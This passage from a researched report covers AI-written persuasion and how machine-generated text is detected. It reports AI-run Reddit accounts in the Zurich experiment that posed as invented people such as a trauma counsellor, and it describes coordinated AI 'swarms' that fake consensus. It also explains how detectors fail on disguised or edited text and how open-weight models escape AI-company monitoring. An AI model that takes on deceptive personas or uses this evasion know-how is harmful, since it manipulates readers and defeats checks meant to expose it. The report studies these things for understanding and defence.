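- Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, object that the team did not control for other bots or for the way the forum rewards deltas. Some of the users it persuaded may have been bots themselves.
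- The accounts lied. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, examined 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal or professional identity. A delta for a fake trauma counsellor may be a response to the invented experience more than to the argument. The released comments are not labelled by reply type, so outsiders cannot rerun the comparison.

The comparison between generic and personalised replies is sounder because the team randomly assigned posts to each type. Their rates of 17% and 18% are statistically indistinguishable, which is consistent with the small effect of tailoring in the survey experiments.

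The researchers also reported that no user had said they suspected AI wrote the comments. However, Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Alpert and Adams.

### Manufactured agreement

A crowd of ordinary accounts may matter more than a single persuasive one. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of "swarms" of AI-run accounts that work with little human supervision. The accounts keep stable identities, pursue a common goal while varying their wording, and adapt to the responses they get.

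People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. This is sensible when those others reached their views independently, because their agreement is then some evidence for the opinion, but a hundred accounts run by one operator provide no more evidence than one person would. Readers who mistake the accounts for a hundred people will give the opinion too much weight and may repeat it, so that real people help to spread it. Earlier bot networks could attempt this too, but they tended to post identical text at suspiciously similar times. Language models make it easier for operators to vary both the wording and the timing.

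Parts of this have good support. Repetition makes statements seem truer, a well-established finding called the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how campaigns exploited this effect before generative AI by posting one message from many accounts. The Zurich accounts showed that AI-written personas could take part in a busy forum for months, but they were not a test of manufactured agreement. Jaidka and Ahmed's archive has 1,532 comments spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts hardly ever appeared in the same thread.

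Schroeder and colleagues expect the harms mainly where platforms reward engagement and do little to check who is posting. They list trends that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified outlets. They also note that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the cost and slow pace of human labour, which AI could remove.

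### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that the 2016 operation had plenty of content but reached few people who were open to persuasion. They think demand limits misinformation more than supply does. Even before ChatGPT, there were more false stories online than anyone could read. People have a fixed amount of time and spend most of it on sources they know. Those who consume a lot of misinformation generally seek it out because it suits what they already believe. If supply doubles, twice as many false stories compete for the same attention. Better writing adds little if readers were already satisfied with the existing stories.

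Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it. *Generative Propaganda* reports interviews with fact-checkers, officials and political consultants in Taiwan and India, which suggest that deception was not the main use of AI in propaganda there. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risk.

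A rough calculation shows why reach matters so much. Suppose an operation gets a GPT-3 article in front of 1% of 10 million voters, and that it works as well as in Goldstein's survey, where agreement rose by 19.1 percentage points:

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.191 = 19,100 people

Replacing the machine-written text with the original propaganda, which had an effect of 23 points, would add 3,900 people. Doubling the number of readers would add 19,100. If only 14% of the effect survived for ten months, as with the AI conversations, about 2,700 of the 19,100 people first persuaded would still agree. Even this overstates the likely influence, because real readers skim and can agree with a claim about Syria without changing their vote. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues accept that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness, and that few people outside a paid survey will spend 14 minutes arguing politics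 with a stranger.

The threat reports that AI companies publish about misuse of their models fit the sceptics' account so far. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, these reports document attempts to generate comments and fake personas, including for campaigns that failed to gain traction. But a company can report only the misuse it catches on its own service, and nobody can monitor open-weight models in the same way, because anyone can download them and run them privately. In the 2025 experiments, extra training made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

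The sceptics' case is weaker on distribution than on demand. Recommendation systems can show people stories they never looked for, as Google Discover did with the AI-generated French news sites, though these sites remained a small part of what people read. Schroeder and colleagues think the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites with few visitors, is meant mainly for the software that collects training text for language models. If so, a chatbot could later repeat the network's claims to people who have never seen the sites.

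Altay and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier treat misinformation as a symptom of deeper social problems. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that it can also worsen those problems, and that the problems then make people more receptive to misinformation. If they are right, an experiment that measures only the direct effect of one article will miss part of the harm.

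Election evidence is easy to misread because it often combines different media. Schroeder and colleagues cite deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but a doctored video of a candidate is not evidence about the effect of machine-written articles. Fabricated news outlets such as DC Weekly are a closer comparison for text. Their documented successes were a few invented stories that real people chose to spread.

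Simon and Altay's conclusion also covers only 2024. It predates the US midterms of November 2026, by which time anyone could use the kinds of model that beat the debaters. A lack of exposed operations would be less reassuring now than in 2024, because by 2025, according to Axios, the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations.

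### When people dismiss genuine writing

Machine-written text can do harm without persuading anyone, because it gives readers a reason to distrust real people. After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether r/ChangeMyView's users would still trust that they were not talking to bots. In the comments on Retraction Watch's article, one reader said they knew the members of a small Reddit group about a video game well. Another advised them to double-check those members, because Reddit was "basically 95% bots".

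When machine-written posts are rare, such suspicion falls mostly on human-written posts. The corrected estimate for Reddit in October 2024 was that 1.2% of posts were machine-written. Suppose readers rightly suspect 70% of those posts and wrongly suspect 20% of human ones. Then 96% of their suspicions would be wrong, by the same formula as for detectors. On Quora, where the estimate was 40%, 30% of the same readers' suspicions would be wrong.

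Experiments have measured the persuasiveness of machine-written propaganda far more thoroughly than the false dismissal of human writing as machine-written, so nobody can say which does more damage. False accusations can help a politician dismiss a wave of genuine complaints as a bot campaign, or a troll discredit a single critic. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to make such accusations, and suggest that some operators of bot networks may even welcome exposure, since each discovered network makes the remaining, human accounts look less credible. The accused have little evidence to offer in reply, because an ordinary post contains no record of how its author wrote it.

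## Detection from word probabilities

Word choice can be evidence of whether a machine wrote a text, even without a record of how the author worked. One family of detectors, called zero-shot detectors, runs the text through a language model and uses the model's probabilities to check how predictable each word was. These detectors need no training on labelled examples.

### Why generated text is predictable

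Most text generators discard the least likely tokens before choosing the next one. In *GLTR*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) argue that generators can't easily avoid this, because including those tokens makes the text less coherent. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) suggest that generated text also favours likely words because models reproduce the collective habits of the many people whose writing they learn from, whereas an individual chooses words to fit a particular meaning. A reporter explaining why a minister resigned, for example, will name the actual cause, however improbable the word is.

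Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model. *AuthentiGPT* (2023) gives the standard formula, in which n is the number of tokens and log is the natural logarithm:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

Take two six-token sentences, counting the full stop as a token, with invented but plausible probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Log | Token | Probability | Log |
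|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | −2.30 | The | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| minister | 0.02 | −3.91 | minister | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| resigned | 0.1 | −2.30 | resigned | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| on | 0.25 | −1.39 | over | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| Tuesday | 0.2 | −1.61 | marmalade | 0.00001 | −11.51 |
| . | 0.4 | −0.92 | . | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| **Average** | | −2.07 | **Average** | | −3.76 |

The perplexities are exp(2.07) = 7.9 and exp(3.76) = 43. A perplexity of 7.9 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens at each step. Nearly all the difference comes from "marmalade". In a 600-token article, the same substitution would raise the perplexity by less than 2%.

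The simplest detector flags every text whose perplexity is below a threshold. All the methods below try to improve on it.

### GLTR

GLTR uses each token's rank instead of its probability. At every position, a scoring model (a small version of GPT-2, in the public tool) lists all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and GLTR looks up the one that the text actually contains:

rank = 1 + number of tokens with a higher probability

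The output is a coloured copy of the text. Tokens in the top 10 are green, those in the rest of the top 100 yellow, those in the rest of the top 1,000 red, and all others purple. Machine-written text from 2019 was mostly green and yellow. Human writers used words outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often.

Gehrmann and colleagues tested the idea on 300 texts, including New York Times articles and stories by Heliograf, the Washington Post's automated system for local sports and election results. A simple classifier that counted the tokens of each colour had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one that used average probability. They also asked 35 students to judge texts within 90 seconds. The students were right 54% of the time without the colours and 72% with them.

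A reader still has to interpret the colours, and there is no obvious amount of green that marks a text as machine-written. GLTR also doesn't take into account the prompt used to generate a text. If someone asks a model for a story about an unusual subject, the result will contain unusual words, which can make it look human-written.

### DetectGPT

In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared a text's probability under a model with the probabilities of slightly altered versions. They hypothesized that a model's output lies near a local peak of the model's own probability, so almost any small change makes it less likely. Changes to a human-written text can make it more or less likely.

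DetectGPT first blanks out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone. A second model, T5, fills the gaps. After making about 100 altered versions in this way, DetectGPT scores them all with the model suspected of writing the text:

score = (log p(text) − average log p(altered versions)) ÷ standard deviation of log p(altered versions)

If an article has a log probability of −900 and its altered versions average −930 with a standard deviation of 10, its score is 3, which suggests that a machine wrote it. If another article has a log probability of −1,100 and its altered versions average −1,102 with the same standard deviation, its score is 0.2. The second article is less probable overall, but the score depends only on how far the probability falls after the changes.

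On news articles from the XSum collection, DetectGPT had an average AUC of 0.97 across five models, the largest of them GPT-NeoX. Using average log probability alone gave 0.83. But DetectGPT needed probabilities from the model that wrote the text, and these were not available for ChatGPT. When Bao and colleagues used a substitute model for the scoring, DetectGPT's average AUC across the same five models and three kinds of text fell from 0.96 to 0.87. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 0.72. The method was also slow because it had to score a hundred versions of each text.

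### Fast-DetectGPT

Bao and colleagues removed the altered versions. Fast-DetectGPT leaves the text as it is and considers, at each position, which other tokens the model could have chosen there. The model calculates those probabilities anyway when it reads the text, so a single pass is enough:

score = (log p(text) − μ) ÷ σ

Here μ is the expected log probability if the model had sampled every token, and σ is the standard deviation around μ.

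The tropical fruits from the first section (mango 0.5, papaya 0.25, lychee 0.15, durian 0.1) show how this works at one position. The expected log probability is

0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.15 × log 0.15 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −1.21

If the text has "mango", with a log probability of −0.69, this position adds 0.52 to the top of the fraction. If it has "durian", with a log probability of −2.30, the position subtracts 1.09. A generator that drew the fruits in these proportions would average zero. One that favoured likely tokens more strongly, for example because of a low temperature, would average above zero.

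In the original tests, machine-written texts typically scored about 3 and human-written ones about 0. The numerator of the score adds two older measures, the text's log probability and the model's average uncertainty (entropy). When the model that generated the text also scored it, log probability alone had an average AUC of 0.87 and entropy alone had 0.50, which is no better than chance. Fast-DetectGPT, which uses entropy to correct the log probability, reached 0.99.

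Fast-DetectGPT finished in 4 minutes a task that took DetectGPT 22 hours, and its AUC on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4 was 0.93. Its main practical limit is that it needs the probabilities of all possible tokens, which makers of proprietary models generally do not release. Users can score the text with an open-weight model instead, or estimate the missing probabilities, as *Glimpse* (2024) does.

### Binoculars

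Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, set out to solve what they call the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector given the answer without the request calculates a high perplexity because "capybara" and "astrophysicist" appear together, and it wrongly classifies the text as human-written.

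Binoculars compares the text's perplexity with the perplexity to expect from a machine writing in the same context. It uses two closely related models that split text into the same tokens. In the standard version, model A is Falcon-7B-Instruct and model B is Falcon-7B:

log perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p_A(token | earlier tokens)

log cross-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ Σᵥ p_B(v | earlier tokens) × log p_A(v | earlier tokens)

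score = log perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

The inner sum, over v, covers every token that could come next. Cross-perplexity therefore measures how unlikely model B's predictions for each token are, on average, under model A. Scores below the published threshold of 0.901 indicate machine-generated text.

These invented figures show the effect of the correction:

| Text | Log perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score |
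|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, ordinary subject | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Human-written, ordinary subject | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.04 |
| Machine-written, capybara | 2.6 | 3.5 | 0.74 |
| Human-written, capybara | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.03 |

No perplexity threshold can separate the machine-written texts from the human ones, because the machine's capybara story has a higher perplexity (2.6) than the person's ordinary article (2.5). The ratio of perplexity to cross-perplexity separates them easily. Once a story is about a capybara with a telescope, neither model can predict well what comes next, so the cross-perplexity rises along with the perplexity. The ratio therefore measures whether the wording is more surprising than the situation warrants. It does little to correct for the first appearance of "capybara", which neither model expected, but that is one token among many.

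The capybara story that GPT-4 wrote scored 0.73 on Binoculars, well inside the machine range, while DetectGPT classified it as human. Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts across news, creative writing and student essays, at a false positive rate of 0.01%. It also correctly classified 99.67% of essays by people learning English, whose writing some commercial detectors had often wrongly flagged as machine-generated.

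Binoculars can mistake human-written texts that models have memorised for machine-generated ones. It flagged three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried, and the US Constitution scored 0.76. A news article that quotes a well-known speech or legal clause at length could presumably trigger a false alarm for the same reason.

### RAIDAR

Anyone who can use a chatbot can use RAIDAR, because it needs no probabilities. Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024), in *Raidar*, give a text to a model with a request such as "Help me polish this" and measure how much comes back unchanged:

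similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits) ÷ (length of the longer text)

When models rewrite text, they tend to alter machine-written text less than human-written text. In one example, a model replaced almost all of a person's restaurant review, which began "Ok yeah, the service can be a little high falutin'", but left most of a machine-written review of the same restaurant alone. The similarity between the original and the rewrite depends on how many edits it takes to turn one into the other. If a model rewrites a 500-character paragraph in 480 characters, 75 edits give a similarity of 0.85, and 250 edits give 0.5.

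RAIDAR repeats this with several requests and passes the similarities to a simple classifier. The classifier has to learn from labelled examples, so RAIDAR is not strictly zero-shot. *Learning to Rewrite* (2024) trains the rewriting model to widen the gap. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) also uses the number of edits to guess which model wrote a text, on the hypothesis that a model changes its own output least.

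RAIDAR worked much better on some kinds of writing than on others. Mao and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of machine-written texts caught (100 is perfect). RAIDAR scored 95 on computer code and 88 on Yelp reviews, but only 60 on paragraphs of news, where GPTZero scored 50 and DetectGPT 38. If half the news paragraphs were machine-written, as in the collection they came from, flagging every paragraph would have scored 67. RAIDAR may do worse on news because professional news prose is already close to what a model produces when asked to polish a text, which leaves less to change.

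### Tests on newer models

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, ran the older methods on three recent collections of unedited English text. HART includes text from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a quarter of it is news. *DetectRL-X* (2026) includes DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a sixth is news. GEN uses only open-weight models, such as Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and has no news. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the share of machine-written texts caught at a false positive rate of 5%:

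| Method | HART | DetectRL-X | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.76; 15% | 0.56; 9% | 0.43; 9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91; 84% | 0.69; 16% | 0.47; 27% |
| Binoculars | 0.91; 86% | 0.68; 9% | 0.46; 24% |
| CPD (2026) | 0.98; 93% | 0.92; 66% | 0.94; 80% |

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT still worked well on HART, whose generators are mostly from 2024. They were weak on DetectRL-X and slightly worse than guessing overall on GEN. On DetectRL-X, Binoculars was less than twice as likely to flag a machine-written text as it was to flag a human-written one. At those rates, if 5% of a newspaper's submissions were machine-written, 91% of the texts Binoculars flagged would be human-written. At its HART rates, 53% would be.

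The last row is CPD, Tang and colleagues' own detector. It scores each token twice, once with all the earlier text and once with only the token immediately before it. The difference between the two log probabilities is the token's gain from the wider context. CPD then subtracts the gain expected at that point under the scoring model. Machine-written tokens tend to gain more than expected. Tang and colleagues chose CPD's settings on a separate part of GEN, which may have helped it there, but it also did best on the other two collections. The probabilities therefore still contain a usable signal where the older formulas fail.

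*Beyond Global Scalars* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar declines on MIRAGE, another recent collection. On text that models had written from scratch, average log probability had an AUC of 0.49, DetectGPT 0.64 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.78. At a false positive rate of 5%, DetectGPT detected fewer than 3% of the machine-written texts, so it flagged human writing more often than machine writing. The scoring model was very small, which may have lowered the scores of all three methods, though trained detectors did much better in the same test.

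*DetectZoo* (2026) repeated an earlier comparison on XSum news articles. Its detectors had an average AUC of 0.64 on ChatGPT's text. They did best on articles that a model had generated and worst on human articles that a model had rewritten. None of these results covers undisguised news from the leading models of late 2026, so a newspaper would have to test such a detector on that kind of text before relying on it.

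### Why the signal depends on the models

A text's average surprise per token has two parts. If a generator G writes a long text and a model S scores it, the expected log perplexity is

H(G) + KL(G‖S)

The entropy H(G) measures how varied G's choices are, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(G‖S) measures how much G's probabilities differ from S's. A perplexity detector works only if their sum is lower than the log perplexity of human writing.

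Suppose human writing has a log perplexity of 2.8. Text from a generator with an entropy of 2.4 and a divergence of 0.3 has a log perplexity of 2.7, almost the same. Companies then tune their models to follow instructions and give answers people like, which tends to make the wording more uniform. If tuning lowers the entropy to 1.5 and raises the divergence to 0.5, the log perplexity falls to 2.0 and detection is easy. *RADAR* (2023) reported such an effect on XSum news. Average log probability had an AUC of 0.61 on text from LLaMA-7B and 0.98 on text from Vicuna-7B, a version of the same model tuned on chatbot conversations.

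But tuning can also move a model's style far from the text to which the scoring model assigns high probability. If the entropy is 1.4 and the divergence is 1.9, the sum is 3.3, and the machine's text looks more surprising than a person's. Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-OSS-20B. When Tang and colleagues scored its output with Falcon-7B, average log probability had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that the human text was more predictable in 97% of pairs. Reversing the rule would have worked almost perfectly on this model but badly on the larger GPT-OSS-120B, where the AUC was 0.78. An editor who receives an anonymous article doesn't know which model, if any, wrote it, so they can't know which way to apply the rule.

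The choice of scoring model matters just as much. When Tang and colleagues replaced Falcon-7B with its instruction-tuned version, CPD's AUC on GEN fell from 0.94 to 0.80, mainly because human texts scored higher. Researchers now often try several scoring models. *SPADE* (2026), for example, runs Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with pairs of Falcon, LLaMA and Qwen models. A result for Binoculars is therefore hard to interpret without the names of the two models and the threshold.

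### Length, language and editing

Longer texts are easier to classify because random variation between tokens averages out. If machine and human texts differ by 0.2 per token on average, and individual tokens vary with a standard deviation of 1.5, the distance between the two groups, in standard deviations, is roughly

0.2 × √n ÷ 1.5

The formula gives 1.1 for a 64-token post, where the two groups overlap heavily, and 4.3 for a 1,024-token article. It treats tokens as independent, which is only approximately true. In Tang and colleagues' tests, CPD detected 40% of machine-written texts from their first 64 tokens and 80% from their first 256, at a false positive rate of 5%.

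Depending on the language, a detector may miss machine-written text or wrongly flag human writing. Binoculars missed much of the machine-written text in Arabic, Russian, Bulgarian and Urdu, though it seldom flagged human writing. Hans and colleagues suspect that the Falcon models are too weak in these languages to predict what ChatGPT would write. With a threshold set on English text to give a 5% false positive rate, CPD exceeded that rate in seven of eight languages and wrongly flagged 11.8% of human texts in Spanish.

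Editing changes the word choices that these methods measure. On HART, Binoculars' AUC fell from 0.91 on unedited machine-written texts to 0.62 on machine-written drafts revised to seem human, while CPD's fell from 0.98 to 0.91. AI editing of human drafts also makes detection harder, because it makes a person's text look more like a machine's. As such editing increased on GEN, the share of fully machine-written texts that CPD could catch with at most 5% false positives fell from 79% to 52%.

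The hardest test used newer generators, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Li, Wang and colleagues disguised all the machine-written text. Average log probability and Fast-DetectGPT both had an AUC of 0.46, and Binoculars had 0.49. At a false positive rate of 5%, Binoculars caught 4.4% of the disguised texts, about the same as the 5% it would have caught by flagging one text in 20 at random.

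## Trained classifiers and practised human readers

Zero-shot detectors apply a fixed formula, which can fail when text from new models has different word patterns. A trained classifier learns its rule from labelled human and machine-written texts, so its developers can retrain it with examples of a new model's output. The best commercial classifiers make very few errors on undisguised articles, though much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them. People who use chatbots every day can also learn to recognise machine-written text. In one experiment, five of them voting together did as well as the best classifier.

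### How a classifier learns

Developers usually start with an existing language model, such as RoBERTa, and fine-tune it, which means training it further for a new task. The fine-tuned model reads a text and outputs a number, z. A standard formula converts z into p, the estimated probability that a machine wrote the text:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

During training, a program compares p with the correct label and calculates a penalty, called the loss:

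loss = −log p for a machine-written text, or −log(1 − p) for a human-written one

If the classifier gives a reporter's football story a p of 0.9, the loss is 2.30, compared with only 0.11 for a p of 0.1. The program adjusts the model's internal values slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to more texts.

During training, a classifier can reduce its loss by using any difference between the human and machine-written texts, even one unrelated to authorship. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, give an example from a collection of scientific papers. The human text is all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the machine-written text has normal capitals and spacing. A classifier trained on such data could label nearly all of it correctly by checking for capital letters, but would then flag any properly typed article as machine-written. Differences in subject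 or length can mislead it in the same way. Developers therefore clean up the formatting and pair each human text with a machine-written one on the same subject and of similar length.

Researchers choose a classifier's threshold by running it on human texts that were not in its training data. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, they set the threshold so that only 10 of 10,000 human texts score above it. Verifying a very low rate takes many texts. If a detector flags none of n human texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Finding no false positives in 300 human-written news articles therefore rules out only rates above about 1%.

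### Early classifiers

Grover was a language model that could write and detect fake news. Given a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", it generated the rest of the article. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reported that people found its articles more trustworthy than disinformation written by humans. The best other classifiers distinguished its articles from real news with 73% accuracy, while a detector built from Grover itself reached 92%. Zellers and colleagues therefore argued for releasing strong generators publicly. But someone checking an anonymous article rarely knows which generator to build a detector from.

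On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released a more general classifier, trained on text from several AI providers and described in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). According to *AI Correction* (2023), the classifier caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If 5% of the texts it checked were machine-written, 87% of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

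*MAGE* tested classifiers separately on text from unfamiliar models and on unfamiliar kinds of writing. The best detector, which used a language model called Longformer, recognised 90% of machine-written texts and 83% of human ones when only the generating model was new. New kinds of writing were a bigger problem, causing the false positive rate of about 62% mentioned in the first section. Another test combined both difficulties, using news, dialogues, scientific answers and film reviews written by GPT-4, none of which came from collections used in training. The best detector identified 86.54% of these texts.

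### Pangram

Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company, Pangram Labs, tried to reduce false positives. They collected about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots were common. For the documents used in training, they had a language model write a matching version, which they call a "synthetic mirror". For a restaurant review, for instance, they asked for another review of the same restaurant with the same star rating and about the same length. For an essay, they had the model suggest a title and then write a new essay with that title.

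Simply adding more pairs stopped helping at about 40,000 human and machine-written examples for each kind of writing. Even with a million examples in total, accuracy stayed below 98%. Most pairs were so easy that the classifier had nothing left to learn from them. Emi and Spero therefore looked for harder ones:

1. They trained a first classifier on randomly chosen pairs.
2. They ran it over the large pool of human documents and collected those it wrongly flagged.
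3. They added these documents to the training set, labelled as human, along with a synthetic mirror of each.
4. They retrained the classifier and repeated the process until it stopped improving.

The mirrors matter in the third step. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a bland hotel review written by a person. If the developers added only that review, the classifier might learn that all bland hotel reviews are human. If they also added a machine-written review of the same hotel, the classifier would have to use some other difference to tell the two apart.

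Emi and Spero measured the effect on about 4 million human documents that they had kept out of training:

| Kind of writing | False positive rate before | After retraining on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.55% | 0.001% |
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Texts by learners of English | 1.44% | 0.01% |
| All kinds, weighted | 2.29% | 0.02% |

Across a million human-written documents, the overall improvement would reduce false positives from 22,900 to 200. A detector can reduce false positives by flagging fewer texts overall, but Pangram still caught over 97% of the texts from each of eight language models at a false positive rate of 1%.

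The 0.001% figure for news is less certain than it looks. News made up 500,000 of the 28 million documents. If it had the same share of the 4 million test documents, the test included about 71,000 news articles, and the figure represents roughly one of them. The test documents also came from the same sources as the training data. When Emi and Spero left all email out of training, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails released from the bankrupt energy company Enron. After they trained it on most of those emails, it made no errors on the remaining 1,000.

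The 2024 classifier only distinguished human-written text from machine-written text. Adam and colleagues report that Pangram's newer service also estimates how much of a document is AI-generated, AI-assisted and human-written.

### GPTZero

GPTZero began as a detector that measured perplexity and how much it varied within a text. It is now a trained classifier. Adam and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked for the company, list 16 million news documents in its training database. They keep the model's design secret but describe its output in detail.

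GPTZero classifies a document as human, AI or mixed. It divides the AI class into texts that a model wrote, texts that a model wrote and then rephrased, and "polished" texts, which a person wrote and a model improved. The mixed class removes an ambiguity in detectors with only two classes, where a score of 50% could mean either that a machine certainly wrote half the document or that there is a 50% chance that a machine wrote all of it.

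The classifier also scores each sentence. Adam and colleagues train it for both tasks at once by adding the two losses:

total loss = document loss + α × sentence loss

A larger α gives more weight to classifying individual sentences correctly. An editor can use the sentence scores to find the suspicious part of an article, which is not possible with a single score for the whole article.

To create polished examples, Adam and colleagues had a model improve human texts and measured how similar each result was to the original, much as RAIDAR does. They discarded texts that had hardly changed, because these could teach the classifier to flag human writing. They also discarded texts that had changed so much that a model could have written them without the original. GPTZero labelled 4,175 of 4,631 polished texts correctly, or 90%. Of the rest, it labelled 247 as AI, 205 as human and 4 as mixed.

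Because "polished" is a subclass of the AI class, a newspaper that lets reporters use a model to correct grammar would need to check the subclass as well as the main label.

### What the companies' tests show

Adam and colleagues compared GPTZero with its competitors on five kinds of writing, with 1,000 human and 1,000 machine-written texts for each. The machine-written ones came from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast, which makes this one of the more up-to-date tests. News was not included. The paper gives accuracy and catch rates, from which we can calculate the false positive rates. With equal numbers of human and machine-written texts,

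false positive rate = 1 + catch rate − 2 × accuracy

This gives the following results, up to rounding:

| Kind of writing | GPTZero: caught | Wrongly flagged | Pangram: caught | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 99.2% | 0.4% | 87.2% | 0% |
| Creative writing | 97.4% | 0% | 96.0% | 0% |
| Essays | 99.7% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Reviews of scientific papers | 99.7% | 0% | 97.2% | 0% |
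| Product reviews | 98.3% | 0% | 88.8% | 0% |

Adam and colleagues emphasise that Pangram missed more, but it also wrongly flagged almost nobody. A lower threshold might have caught more of the abstracts while producing a few false positives. The same test confirms that the older zero-shot methods have declined. At a false positive rate of 1%, Binoculars caught 42% of the essays and none of the abstracts.

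Each company's own test favoured its own product. In Emi and Spero's comparison on 1,976 documents in 2024, Pangram was 99% accurate and GPTZero missed 10% of the machine-written texts. The two companies' results could both be correct, since the detectors and the texts had changed by 2026, but a company chooses which texts to test and when to publish. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a standard test makes cherry-picking possible.

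### Independent tests

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID*, a shared test of over 6 million machine-written texts from 11 models, covering eight kinds of writing. They ran 12 detectors, four of them commercial, and tried to set each one's threshold to give a false positive rate of 5%, but could not get ZeroGPT's rate below 16.9%. They did not test Pangram.

Results depended heavily on which model had written the text. A classifier trained only on GPT-2's output caught 96% of GPT-2's texts but only 34% of GPT-4's. GPTZero caught every news article by ChatGPT and GPT-4 but only 28% of those by GPT-2 and 19% of those by Mistral, an open-weight model. Companies that make detectors have good reason to concentrate on popular chatbots, but an operator who wants to avoid the supervision of an AI company may choose an open-weight model. Adam and colleagues still list weaker, older models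 among GPTZero's possible blind spots.

A later independent test was much more favourable to the commercial detectors. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 300 news articles. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a matching version of every passage. The two economists, both at the University of Chicago, declare no financial or personal conflicts of interest. These are their results with a threshold of 0.5:

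| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine-written passages missed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 text | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

A low miss rate means little by itself. The old RoBERTa classifier in the last row missed few machine-written passages because it flagged nearly everything. The small difference between 0% and 0.7% in the column for human passages also matters. If 0.5% of a platform's posts were machine-written, about 59% of GPTZero's flags would be wrong at the rates in the table.

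Jabarian and Imas suggest that users first decide what false positive rate they can tolerate, then compare how many AI-written texts each detector misses at that rate. Only Pangram met a limit of 0.5% without missing many more texts. They also tried a limit of 0.01%, but their sample is too small to test it, because a single wrong flag among 1,992 passages is a false positive rate of 0.05%. Even Pangram's result of zero false positives is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15%.

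The highest score comes from a competition described in *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The organisers, from universities, Meta and Amazon, provided 73,193 texts, which were New York Times articles and counterparts generated by six language models, including GPT-4o. Eleven teams submitted results. The winners combined several fine-tuned classifiers and had an F1 score of 1.0000 (1 is perfect). Four other teams scored above 0.99.

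However, the training and test texts came from the same collection, which used one newspaper and six models. The competition therefore shows that classifiers can separate familiar sources almost perfectly, as *MAGE* had already suggested, but it gives little evidence of how they would perform on an unfamiliar website or a newer model. Identifying which model had written a text was harder, with the best team scoring 0.95 and the fourth-best 0.76.

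Commercial detectors can still miss machine-written text that has been reworded to avoid detection. In tests on such text, their detection rates ranged from nearly 100% to below 50%. GPTZero did better than Pangram in a test by GPTZero's own company, but worse in Jabarian and Imas's test.

### Writers whose first language is not English

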